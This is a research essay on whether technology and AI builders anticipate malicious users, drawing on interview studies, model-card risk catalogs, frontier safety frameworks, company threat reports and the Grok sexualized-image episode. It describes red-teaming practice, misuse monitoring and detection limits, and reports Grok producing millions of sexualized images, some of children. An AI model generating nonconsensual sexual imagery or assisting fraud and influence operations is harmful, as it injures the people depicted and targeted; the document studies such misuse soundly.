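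The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied whether Facebook contributed to attacks on refugees in Germany. They found that attacks rose with anti-refugee posts mainly in towns where more people used social media. Those towns may differ from others in ways that also affect violence, so Müller and Schwarz used Facebook and internet outages as a natural experiment. The link weakened during outages, which makes it more likely that Facebook itself contributed. But because an outage cuts off every use of Facebook at once, this result cannot show whether posts made people hostile or helped already hostile people find each other and act. Some of the attacks may also have happened later without Facebook, in which case it affected their timing more than their number.

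Easier communication does not always increase violence. Among the studies of mobile phones that Danning lists, several linked better coverage to an increase in violent collective action in Africa. But one linked it to fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in Iraq, and another linked phones to a decrease in violent contention in Myanmar. Phones may let victims call for help or informers report ambushes as readily as they let attackers recruit.

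Given these findings, a forecast of misuse cannot easily assume that a fixed share of users will attempt harm. An estimate based on a friendly town or a product's first enthusiastic customers may be accurate for those people but far too low for a place with a history of persecution. Designers would need to know where hostility already exists, which public records often show, as the German votes of 1924 did. Radio's designers could also have asked who might gain control of the transmitters and what they would want to broadcast.

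## Interviews with the people who build technology

Interviews are the most direct way to learn whether builders consider who might use their product to do harm, and what stops them if they don't. The main studies all appeared in 2022 or later, after election interference and deepfakes were widely known in software, so they cannot show what designers pictured twenty years earlier. People also like to sound responsible, so what builders report doing is better evidence than what they say is important.

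### Builders who had not thought about misusers

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American universities. Nine worked mainly on AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had seen their own projects have some. Yet none looked for such consequences proactively. Ten said they spent too little time thinking about them, and four said they spent none. The researchers considered consequences mainly when they had to, such as for a grant application or a conference's ethics statement.

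Even if the sample had been random, which it was not, a result of zero in 20 would be compatible with about 14% of all researchers routinely looking ahead. "Unintended consequences" also covers harms that involve no misuse, so the figures reflect a general habit of not looking ahead.

Several of the researchers reasoned from their own motives. One said that "researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful", and another thought that work aimed at solving a social problem needed less scrutiny. This reasoning resembles the idealized-user assumption, but it relies on the maker's good intentions and doesn't consider the user.

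One language researcher considered the possibility of misuse but dismissed it, because anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news "probably wouldn't even have used our model". The researcher may well have been right about that model, but if every researcher reasons this way, nobody will examine the model that people do use to produce fake news.

Another researcher released a demonstration and expected few visitors, as is usual for research prototypes. The public submitted more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it. Like the founders of Amsterdam's Digital City, the researcher had misjudged how many people would come, which is a different error from misjudging what they were like.

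Companies that build products on top of other firms' AI models may have a similar blind spot. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) describes interviews with such developers about "AI safety". They consistently talked about local engineering failures, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), privacy leaks, bias and unreliability. Of these, only the leaks suggest someone who means harm. The term may have influenced their answers, since engineers often use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks.

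### Builders who knew about misusers

Makers of security software think about attackers as part of their job, so they should anticipate misuse better than most designers. *Security and Privacy Software Creators’ Perspectives on Unintended Consequences* (Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 of them, mostly from the United States and the European Union. The interviewees worked on products such as encrypted email, password managers and private browsers, and ten had more than ten years' experience. Most acknowledged that harmful people could use their software. The director of an anonymity network said it would be "naive" to think otherwise, and a developer of a social network said the network had attracted ISIS.

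The developers interviewed mostly missed harm to people other than their customers. They wanted to protect users from surveillance and hackers, but told interviewers they had not considered threat models for bystanders and non-users. Someone who receives abuse from an encrypted email account is one such non-user. The developer of one encrypted email service used a threat model for every new feature, but said the company had no process for dealing with harmful users beyond closing abusive accounts and taking a few measures against spam.

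A maker of software that detects stalkerware (hidden programs for spying on someone's phone) said complaints rose after the team added warnings for victims, possibly because the warnings also alerted the stalker in some cases. The team had pictured a stalker but, like the Twitter designers who hid list notifications from victims of harassment, had not worked out what the abuser would do or see after the change.

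In other cases the builder foresaw the misuse and went ahead. The chief executive of a password manager company planned a feature that would let managers see which websites their employees logged in to, and said without being asked that managers might use it for surveillance.

Some companies deliberately limited what they knew about their users. A company that promises not to track its customers cannot easily find out which of them are criminals, and one that encrypts messages end to end cannot read them. To learn more about the people who misuse their products, these companies would have to take away some of the privacy that attracted ordinary users.

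The interviewers had also prepared a list of topics from nine published ethics toolkits. The builders mentioned only a narrow range of consequences until the interviewers raised these topics. They then thought of others that many of them had never considered. Their ignorance was evidently easy to correct, though much of the list, such as accessibility and environmental impact, has little to do with misuse.

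Contributors to deepfake software could hardly treat misuse as rare. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, cite a 2019 finding that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the consent of the person shown. They interviewed eleven men from one open-source project, which publishes its code for anyone to copy and change. The project's leaders opposed such pornography and banned people who asked for help with making it. But they felt unable to do much more, for three reasons:

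- The project's licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose, and anyone could remove a filter from it.
- The original face-swapping method was already public, so other projects would replace theirs.
- The software is a tool, and the user is responsible for what he makes with it. One contributor compared it to paint.

The argument about filters is only partly convincing. A skilled programmer could remove a filter, but as another participant pointed out, people who want to make pornography are often not interested in how the software works, and a restriction would stop many of them. A filter that only experts can remove still lowers the success rate in the formula for expected harm.

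The leaders did act when misuse began to hurt the project. Google had removed it from search results, and GitHub, which hosts the code, had put it behind a login page. One leader said the project published its statement on ethical use in response. Another learned from crash reports that people were making pornography, but he tried not to look at those details because he needed the reports to improve the software. One would expect this behavior from people who had foreseen a harm and accepted it. Other deepfake projects may be less scrupulous, since the researchers chose this one for its willingness to discuss ethics.

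### Testers who play the misuser

Many AI developers now use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system do harm before others do. Red teamers start from a hostile user, so the simple form of the idealized-user assumption does not apply to them, but they may still have a poor picture of that user.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse collections of harmful prompts for testing language models. Twenty treated the work as a search problem, in which they tried as many different inputs as possible and counted how often the model produced something harmful. This approach gives the attacker a method but no identity, motive or victim. Nineteen tested only single messages, although a real misuser can continue the conversation. The interviewers found that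 the question "risk for whom" often went unaddressed.

Ten of the 22 reused existing collections, and so adopted other people's ideas of what counts as harm. One had found that a popular set of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings. Those who chose for themselves often relied on their own judgment. One concentrated on illegal activities as "most important and most straightforward", and gave less weight to fake news about celebrities. Another, building a test for prejudice, asked people about stigmas and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. The programmer in Amsterdam had similarly assumed that his own tastes were typical.

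A few teams began with real users. One collected forum posts in which people discussed how to "tame" a chatbot, and sorted the users' actions into six kinds of risk. This approach can find harms nobody had listed in advance, but only after someone has tried them.

Experts in other fields know a good deal about offenders. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), researchers held workshops in Asia, Europe and North America with experts on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Yet none of the 22 red teamers had done red teaming with anyone from outside computer science. Outsiders also face practical obstacles. One laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models because its tests necessarily produced harmful content.

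This study is less current than its date suggests. One participant said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so at least some of the interviews probably took place in 2024. Fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The study is therefore better evidence about academic red teaming than about what the largest AI companies do.

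Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) got closer to commercial practice in *Organization Matters*, interviewing 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work, many of them at technology companies. More than half had less than a year's experience. When asked whom they were protecting, they gave vague and inconsistent answers, including teenagers, people who easily believe others, and "only consumers" of the company's own shopping platform. One firm went further than most to understand misusers and recruited unusually aggressive users into its red team.

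In eleven of the interviews, people described testing that began only after the software had been built. Fixing a serious flaw at that stage is expensive, and some managers did not want testers to find one. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team, testing a weather forecasting system, discovered that it could switch off the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and the company's leaders angrily ordered the attacks to stop.

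These cases count against the claim that a more accurate picture of misusers would have changed the design. The testers had shown their managers what an attacker could do, and the managers' first response was to restrain the testers. The red teams also had little standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

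Regulation helped only to a degree. One outside expert tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand listed sensitive terms. This test would miss any misuse that avoided those words. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company put its shareholders first and was content to rank second from the bottom on AI safety, because regulators would then be unlikely to single it out. The company based this choice on the risk of penalties, so understanding its users better would not have changed it.

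### The reasons builders give

Builders in very different jobs gave similar reasons for leaving harmful users out of their plans.

| Reason | Who reported it | Does the idealized-user assumption explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Our intentions are good | Do and colleagues; Ramulu and colleagues | Largely |
| Nobody would bother to misuse this | Do and colleagues | Partly, since the builder imagines a misuser but thinks him rare |
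| We have no method | Do and colleagues; Ramulu and colleagues | No |
| We have no time | Do and colleagues | No |
| I have no authority to stop it | Ramulu and colleagues; Ren and colleagues | No |
| It is somebody else's job ("not my layer") | Do and colleagues; Ramulu and colleagues; Widder and colleagues | No |
| We cannot control what users do | Ramulu and colleagues; Widder and colleagues | No |
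| We would seem obstructive | Ren and colleagues | No |

The lack of a method is a common complaint. In *Tech Worker Perspectives on Considering the Interpersonal Implications of Communication Technologies*, Maris, Wagman and colleagues used a design probe (a mock-up meant to provoke discussion) with ten tech workers. They note that few workplace tools help such workers think through how their products affect relationships between people.

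University researchers have little time because their careers depend on publishing quickly. In companies, the people who notice a problem often cannot do anything about it. A privacy engineer at a browser maker said her team had no mandate to stop a feature over an ethical risk, and nobody there worked on ethical issues full-time.

When people treat misuse as "not my layer," they may not notice that nobody is checking for it. Some junior researchers assumed that their advisers had already checked a project for harmful uses, while several professors assumed that ethics courses had prepared the students to do it. Others relied on their university's review board, which protects the people who take part in a study. American rules exclude a project's effects on society from the board's review.

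Most of the reasons builders give in interviews for not addressing misuse, such as lack of time, would stop even a builder who pictured the misuser accurately. But interviews probably understate the role of the idealized-user assumption. People who never thought of a misuser can't give that as their reason, and "we had no time" sounds better than "it never crossed my mind". Practical limits can also lead to the assumption. If a team sets aside no time to discuss misuse, its members can work for years without anyone describing a misuser to them.

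The five larger studies cover only 84 people, and almost none of them worked at the companies that build the most capable AI models. The three earlier studies drew their participants mainly from North America and Europe. The five studies can show that a reason exists, but not how common it is or which reason matters most.

There is some evidence that people who become aware of a possible harm change a design when they can do so easily. Three of the university researchers dropped a project or an idea after learning of a harmful consequence, and one of them had an adviser who rejected a proposal because it had "some negative use cases". A professor can easily abandon an idea before the work begins, whereas the weather company had already built its system.

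## AI developers' written risk lists compared with recorded harms

Researchers interview a few dozen developers at a time, but written risk documents exist for thousands of AI systems. Many developers publish their model with a model card, a short document that describes the model's uses, limits and risks. If developers tend to forget about harmful users, misuse should appear less often in these cards than in reports of actual harm.

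*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks AI developers list with recorded harms. It used a July 2024 copy of every model card on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals publish AI models.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Models on the site | 765,973 |
| Models with a card | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section on risks, limits, bias, misuse or similar | 64,116 |
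| Cards whose section described any risk | 9,668 |
| Cards left after removing copied sections | 2,672 |

Most of the difference between 64,116 and 9,668 came from 52,983 cards whose developers had left Hugging Face's template unchanged, including its request for risk details. Only about 2% of all cards described a risk. The share of cards with a risk section had also fallen slightly, from 17% in October 2022 to 14%. The researchers suspect that many newer models are adapted from larger ones, and that their developers reuse the larger models' risk sections.

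These blanks are weak evidence for the idealized-user assumption. Most of the developers who wrote nothing about misuse also wrote nothing about errors, even though anyone who has built a model knows that it makes them. Lack of time or interest explains the blanks at least as well as a belief that all users would be decent.

One remedy is to make the statement compulsory. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, once required authors to describe the broader impact of their work. Such a requirement probably prompts some thought, as interviews by Do and colleagues suggest, but it comes late, because authors have already finished the research when they submit a paper.

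### Three lists of risks

Rao and colleagues compared the cards with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository contains 967 risks from 43 frameworks, mostly by academic researchers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused harm or failed, contained 869 incidents in January 2025. The researchers counted 37,401 mentions of a risk in the cards. They included copies because the other two collections can also list the same risk or harm more than once.

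| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

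(The 40% is what remains after subtracting the other categories.)

Malicious use was more than five times as common among the recorded incidents as among the risks developers mentioned. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents, or about 130 cases. Disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence made up another 7%. The researchers conclude that both groups of experts have a blind spot for malicious use, and that the developers' is larger.

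Rao and colleagues had far too much text to sort by hand, so they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. It picked out each risk in a card and rewrote it as a short phrase beginning with a verb, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". It then assigned each phrase to a category three times, and the researchers kept any category that came up at least twice. GPT-4o sorted the incident descriptions in the same way.

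On 50 cards, GPT-4o's labels for which risks were present matched human judgments 90% of the time. On 50 risks, its category labels matched 84% of the time, though with so small a sample the true figure could be between about 71% and 92%. Its labels also matched 83% of the existing human labels for the MIT risks. The researchers then reviewed the whole catalog of unique risks by hand and found less than 1% in the wrong category. They report no accuracy figure for the incidents.

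That omission affects one of the comparisons. GPT-4o labelled 32 of the MIT risks as malicious use when people had put them in other categories. Rao and colleagues reasonably reply that the categories overlap and that many of these labels were not really errors. However, people assigned the labels behind the researchers' 17% misuse share, while GPT-4o assigned those behind the incidents' 22%. If the model added misuse labels to incidents at the same rate, and missed few real cases, this would account for about three of the five percentage points of difference. So it is uncertain whether academic researchers neglect misuse at all. The gap between the developers' 4% and the incidents' 22% is much too large for this to explain.

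The developers' share is 4% in the paper's catalog of 2,863 unique risks, the same as in the 37,401 mentions, most of which might be copied from a few popular cards. If both figures are right, copying did not cause the gap.

### Whether the developers missed the harms

In the comparison, misuse makes up a smaller share of the risks developers list than of recorded incidents. This gap could exist even if every developer predicted the misuse of their own model. Suppose 1,000 developers each list four risks. Ten make software that generates faces, and each includes fraud in their list. The other 990 make programs that sort text, and they list only technical faults. Every developer has described their own model correctly, but fraud makes up only 10 of 4,000 mentions, or 0.25%. If swindlers use the ten face generators heavily enough, fraud can still make up a fifth of all incidents.

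Hugging Face probably resembles this example to some degree. Language models made up 62% of the models with usable cards, and many cards describe small models with narrow purposes. The misuse cases that Rao and colleagues cite from the database involve deepfakes, such as videos used to swindle immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Other incidents involve systems that have little to do with Hugging Face, including a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. Rao and colleagues did not match incidents to models. A better test would identify the model behind each incident and check whether its card had warned of that harm beforehand.

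The database is also an imperfect record of harm. Contributors submit news reports, volunteer editors review them, and the researchers acknowledge that media coverage may be biased. A faked video of a congressman is probably more likely to make the news than another scam of a familiar type, and people who have suffered stalking or extortion often have good reason to avoid journalists. Slow harms, such as lost jobs, rarely produce a specific event to report. The true share of misuse could therefore be well above or below 22%.

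The shares also don't reflect severity. In one recorded incident, the first woman to appear in an image search for "CEO" was a Barbie doll, after eleven rows of men. That incident counts as much as the fraud against the immigrants. To prevent the most suffering, a developer would need to know how many people each kind of incident hurt and how badly, not just how many incidents of each kind were recorded.

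Model cards are also read by people who want to build something with the model, and it helps them to know that it performs poorly on a certain dialect. A warning about fraud would be most useful to the victims, who will never see the card. Some developers may also prefer not to publish ideas for misuse, and Rao and colleagues note that malicious people could exploit a list of a model's failures. A risk's absence from a card is therefore not reliable evidence that the developer failed to think of it.

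Even so, the cards give some support to the idea that developers think too little about misusers. When developers did mention misuse, they were often vague. The card for one text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", and another developer warned of greater risk "if used irresponsibly". Neither warning specifies a kind of user or a kind of harm, so neither would count as a prediction. But developers could be very precise about technical faults, such as trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). This suggests that they knew much more about their models than about the people who might abuse them.

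The researchers think that experts underrate misuse because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. That explanation is not very convincing for fraud, which is among the most predictable uses of a new means of communication. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a well-known list of risks from language models that already included malicious use as one of its six main groups. Developers who needed a reminder to consider misuse could have found one there or elsewhere. Some evidently did, since misuse's share of the unique risks in the cards rose about fourfold between 2022 and 2024.

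A more practical explanation is that the people who know about fraudsters seldom write model cards. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the discussions of more than 45 specialists on open AI models. It describes a divide between the fields of "trust and safety", which protects an online service's users from harmful people and content, and "responsible AI". The two fields use different terms and lists of harms, and belong to different organizations and professional cultures, so they share little of what they learn.

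### The misusers that leading companies describe

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish much longer risk documents. Each has a frontier safety framework, which sets out the severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. They also publish system cards, which are detailed reports on particular models. The companies revise their frameworks often. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026.

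These policies assume that some users will be malicious. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out three arguments the company might use to show that a dangerous model is safe from malicious users: that they cannot get harmful help from it, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much damage, or that only people who will not misuse it have access. OpenAI also tries to test models with the skill and tools a determined attacker would have.

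Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes potential misusers in more detail. One is a person or group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Another is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities that is trying to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. For models that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that AI companies also guard against their own employees, "up to and including the company's CEO".

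Companies differ in how much they worry about insiders. Google DeepMind judges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that background checks and access limits are enough for now to keep its staff from misusing dangerous capabilities. The history of German radio is a reason to take Anthropic's concern about insiders seriously, since the people who did the most harm with the transmitters were those in charge of them.

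The designers of earlier technologies were often right about their users' skills but wrong about their motives. The AI developers' frameworks assume that some users have bad motives, and they describe those users' skills and resources in detail. But they mostly lack published estimates of how many such users there are. In the formula for expected harm, a capability threshold covers how often an attempt succeeds and how much damage it does, but not the share of users who try. Google DeepMind comes closest to considering that share, because it may take past misuse attempts into account when judging whether its safeguards are adequate. The companies may have better estimates that they keep private, perhaps because publishing them would help attackers.

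The table shows how formally each company treats different kinds of misusers. A threshold is a level of model ability at which the company must have particular safeguards in place.

| Misuser | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice making a known biological or chemical weapon | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, and a lower one for less severe attacks |
| Experts making a new biological weapon | Threshold | Threshold | No separate threshold |
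| Hacker | Safeguards that block some tasks | Two thresholds | Threshold |
| Propagandist | Usage policy | Usage rules and monitoring | Exploratory threshold |
| Fraudster, harasser or stalker | Usage policy | General safeguards and monitoring | General safety practices |

The table broadly supports the hypothesis that these companies anticipate malicious users but give their most formal treatment only to those who could cause a catastrophe. None of the three companies has a threshold for ordinary fraud or harassment, although fraud and similar deception were the largest group of misuse incidents in Rao and colleagues' data.

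There are several exceptions. Hackers are common, and they get a good deal of formal attention. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, though the company says research on this is at an early stage. In April 2026 it also added a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm". Nuclear weapons are the opposite kind of exception, a severe risk without a threshold. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but has set no threshold for either. It explains that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting, because the necessary expertise is classified, and that anyone trying to build a weapon would also need material that is very hard to get. Whether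 a company sets a threshold therefore depends partly on whether it can measure the danger, as well as on how severe the harm would be.

### What a threshold adds

A usage policy forbids fraud, and a company can close the accounts of people who break it. This may work well, but a threshold also commits the company to act before any harm occurs. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the release of a model that has reached a "High" level of dangerous ability, and at the "Critical" level it requires them during development too. None of the three frameworks specifies an amount of fraud that would delay a release.

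OpenAI's model Astra was an early test of the Critical level. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Astra had come close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. New monitoring would add about 20% to the computing the company needed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, announced that the model had met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the designation required stronger safeguards.

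Accepting a 20% computing overhead goes beyond writing lists, and the case suggests that a specific picture of an attacker can change how a company builds and releases its product. It is less clear how firmly a threshold binds the company that set it. OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as its model approached the limit, though it had said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. Because of the rewriting, details of the 2025 version may no longer hold.

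Companies also guard against some kinds of misuse for which they have published no threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other fields where the same knowledge can help or harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise includes protection against misuse "at scale" among its measures for public release. Without a published threshold, however, it is harder for outsiders to hold the companies to account.

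### Why common misuse comes second

The companies give reasons for this order of priority. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its framework should "address risks in proportion to their severity". Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

OpenAI is the most explicit. It tracks a danger formally only if the danger meets five criteria:

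1. There is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
2. Tests can measure the relevant ability.
3. The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or as cheaply with the tools of 2021.
5. The damage is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

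Fraud clearly meets the first criterion and might meet the second. It could arguably meet the fourth, because AI sometimes makes fraud cheaper, although swindlers managed without it. It is unlikely to meet the third. If swindlers using a company's model took $1,000 each from a million people a year, the losses would total $1 billion, far below the threshold of hundreds of billions. Fraud also fits the fifth criterion poorly, since banks can recover some of the money and the company can block the swindlers it finds.

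Whether this is the right order depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. Suppose a biological attack would do $200 billion of damage. If a model created a 1% chance of such an attack each year, the expected loss would be $2 billion, twice the loss from the fraud in the example. If the chance was 0.1%, it would be $200 million, a fifth of the fraud loss. These figures are invented and leave out the deaths, which most people would care about most. They show only that rare harms don't automatically outweigh common ones.

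The better argument for putting severe harms first is that a company can learn about fraud from experience. A service with hundreds of millions of users will see attempted fraud almost immediately and can adjust its safeguards. As Shah and colleagues point out, a company cannot wait to observe the most severe harms. By this reasoning, companies need detailed forecasts for harms that have never happened, and good monitoring and a quick response for common ones.

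However, companies learn those lessons only after people have been harmed, and they may still be slow to act, as Meta was with groomers on Instagram. An AI company could avoid that delay by stating in advance how much fraud or harassment it would tolerate and what it would do beyond that level. This would be difficult because a company sees what its users ask for but often not what they do with the answer, so it may not know how much fraud its model has caused.

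Neither approach fully covers manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its main framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, but kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. OpenAI (2026) then published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. This framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, but defines levels of ability only for the other three (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over AI).

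OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible, because a message that persuades voters may look ordinary until someone sends a million copies. The document defines severe risk to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in OpenAI's main framework, but an ordinary scam would still fall far short of it, even if repeated many times, because each incident is counted separately.

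The companies also consider their competitors' safeguards. Google DeepMind considers a release less harmful if similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic no longer promises to unilaterally meet all the standards it recommends for the industry, because it fears that careful developers would fall behind and the least careful would set the pace of development.

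Contributors to deepfake software made a similar argument when they said that other projects would replace theirs. The argument is stronger when applied to fraud than to biological weapons, because many freely available models can already write a convincing scam message. A single company that blocked every swindler might therefore prevent little fraud. But if every company reasons this way, their models together make fraud much easier, even though each model adds little.

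## How AI systems have been misused in practice

Rao and colleagues found that malicious use made up 22% of the recorded incidents they counted, but that share does not show what the misusers did or how many there were. Evidence on both points comes from companies' reports of misuse they caught, studies of what people ask a system to do, and outsiders' counts of incidents or victims. All of it is patchy, and the best figures cover one chatbot over a few weeks.

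### What the companies count

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports about people who tried to use AI for harm. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. They show what inventive misusers do, but may underrepresent common misuse such as ordinary scams.

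| Report | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Notable operations that Anthropic stopped | Routine misuse, and whatever Anthropic did not detect |
| Anthropic, March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse | All other kinds of misuse, and undetected accounts |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Case studies, mostly of scams and covert influence operations | Routine misuse, and much of what the same people did elsewhere |
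| Google, May 2026 | Findings from Gemini, from hacked organizations and from Google's own research | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has the broadest scope of the four because Google also investigates break-ins at other organizations, where it can find attacks made with other companies' AI. It describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use.

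The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned are the closest thing to a count of AI misuse. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The count alone doesn't show what share of users try to do harm, and dividing it by the total number of accounts would give only the share who tried and were caught.

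Detection rates matter most when people compare one year's count of banned accounts with the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5,000 accounts misuse a model every year. The company catches 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second, so it bans 500 accounts and then 1,000. Its published count doubles although misuse has not changed. If the misusers had learned to hide, the count could fall while misuse grew. I would not read much into a rise or fall in any company's numbers without knowing how its detection methods had changed.

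According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. These methods probably work better for malware than for fraud, because a scammer's friendly letter to a stranger looks much like an honest one.

### Fraud and influence operations

Most of the fraud in these reports is of kinds that existed before AI, which now does some of the work more cheaply. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams, in which the swindler courts the victim before asking for money. Anthropic (2025) described a romance scam bot, an online store for stolen payment cards and a service that created synthetic identities. Its September 2026 report adds a network of fake dating apps.

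A handful of cases can't show how much AI-assisted fraud there is, and outside counts don't separate it from other fraud. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 2026) reported that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. However, the totals cover all scam advertisements, and an impression doesn't mean that someone was defrauded. If one impression in a million led to a payment (an invented rate), a billion impressions would lead to a thousand payments.

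A better count would be hard to make because the evidence is scattered. An AI company may see the scammer's script, a social platform the advertisement, and a bank the payment. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Meta did anticipate fraudsters. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four annual risk assessments, but had not properly judged how severe or likely it was. If so, Meta either underestimated the fraudsters or tolerated them. Meta can still contest the findings.

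Influence operations also use several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misusers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different steps. One of its cases involved a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help this person plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

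The same user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. From these, OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI got this unusually good view of an operation only because the user submitted the reports to ChatGPT. Its existing ban on political campaigning shows that it knew about this kind of misuser. But a refusal blocks only one step on one company's service, which may do little to stop an operator who can use other models.

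### The sexualized images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into the social platform X. People can use it privately, either inside X or through its own app and website. They can also tag @Grok in a public conversation on X, where it posts its answer.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how Grok's image features changed. The @Grok account began making images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July, xAI introduced a model that kept faces closer to the original photograph. In August, according to TechSpot, it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content. On 23 and 24 December, it added a button for editing images on X, including other people's.

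On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many of the requests were to undress women, and some were to undress children.

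| Who examined the images | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | At least 41% sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualized, or about 3 million; 101 images of children, or about 23,000 |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

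In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used an AI model to classify the images and checked a hundred by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, reached a higher total partly because it included men and children as well as women and counted swimwear as sexualized. All three classified what the images showed, so none could establish how many of the people in them had consented.

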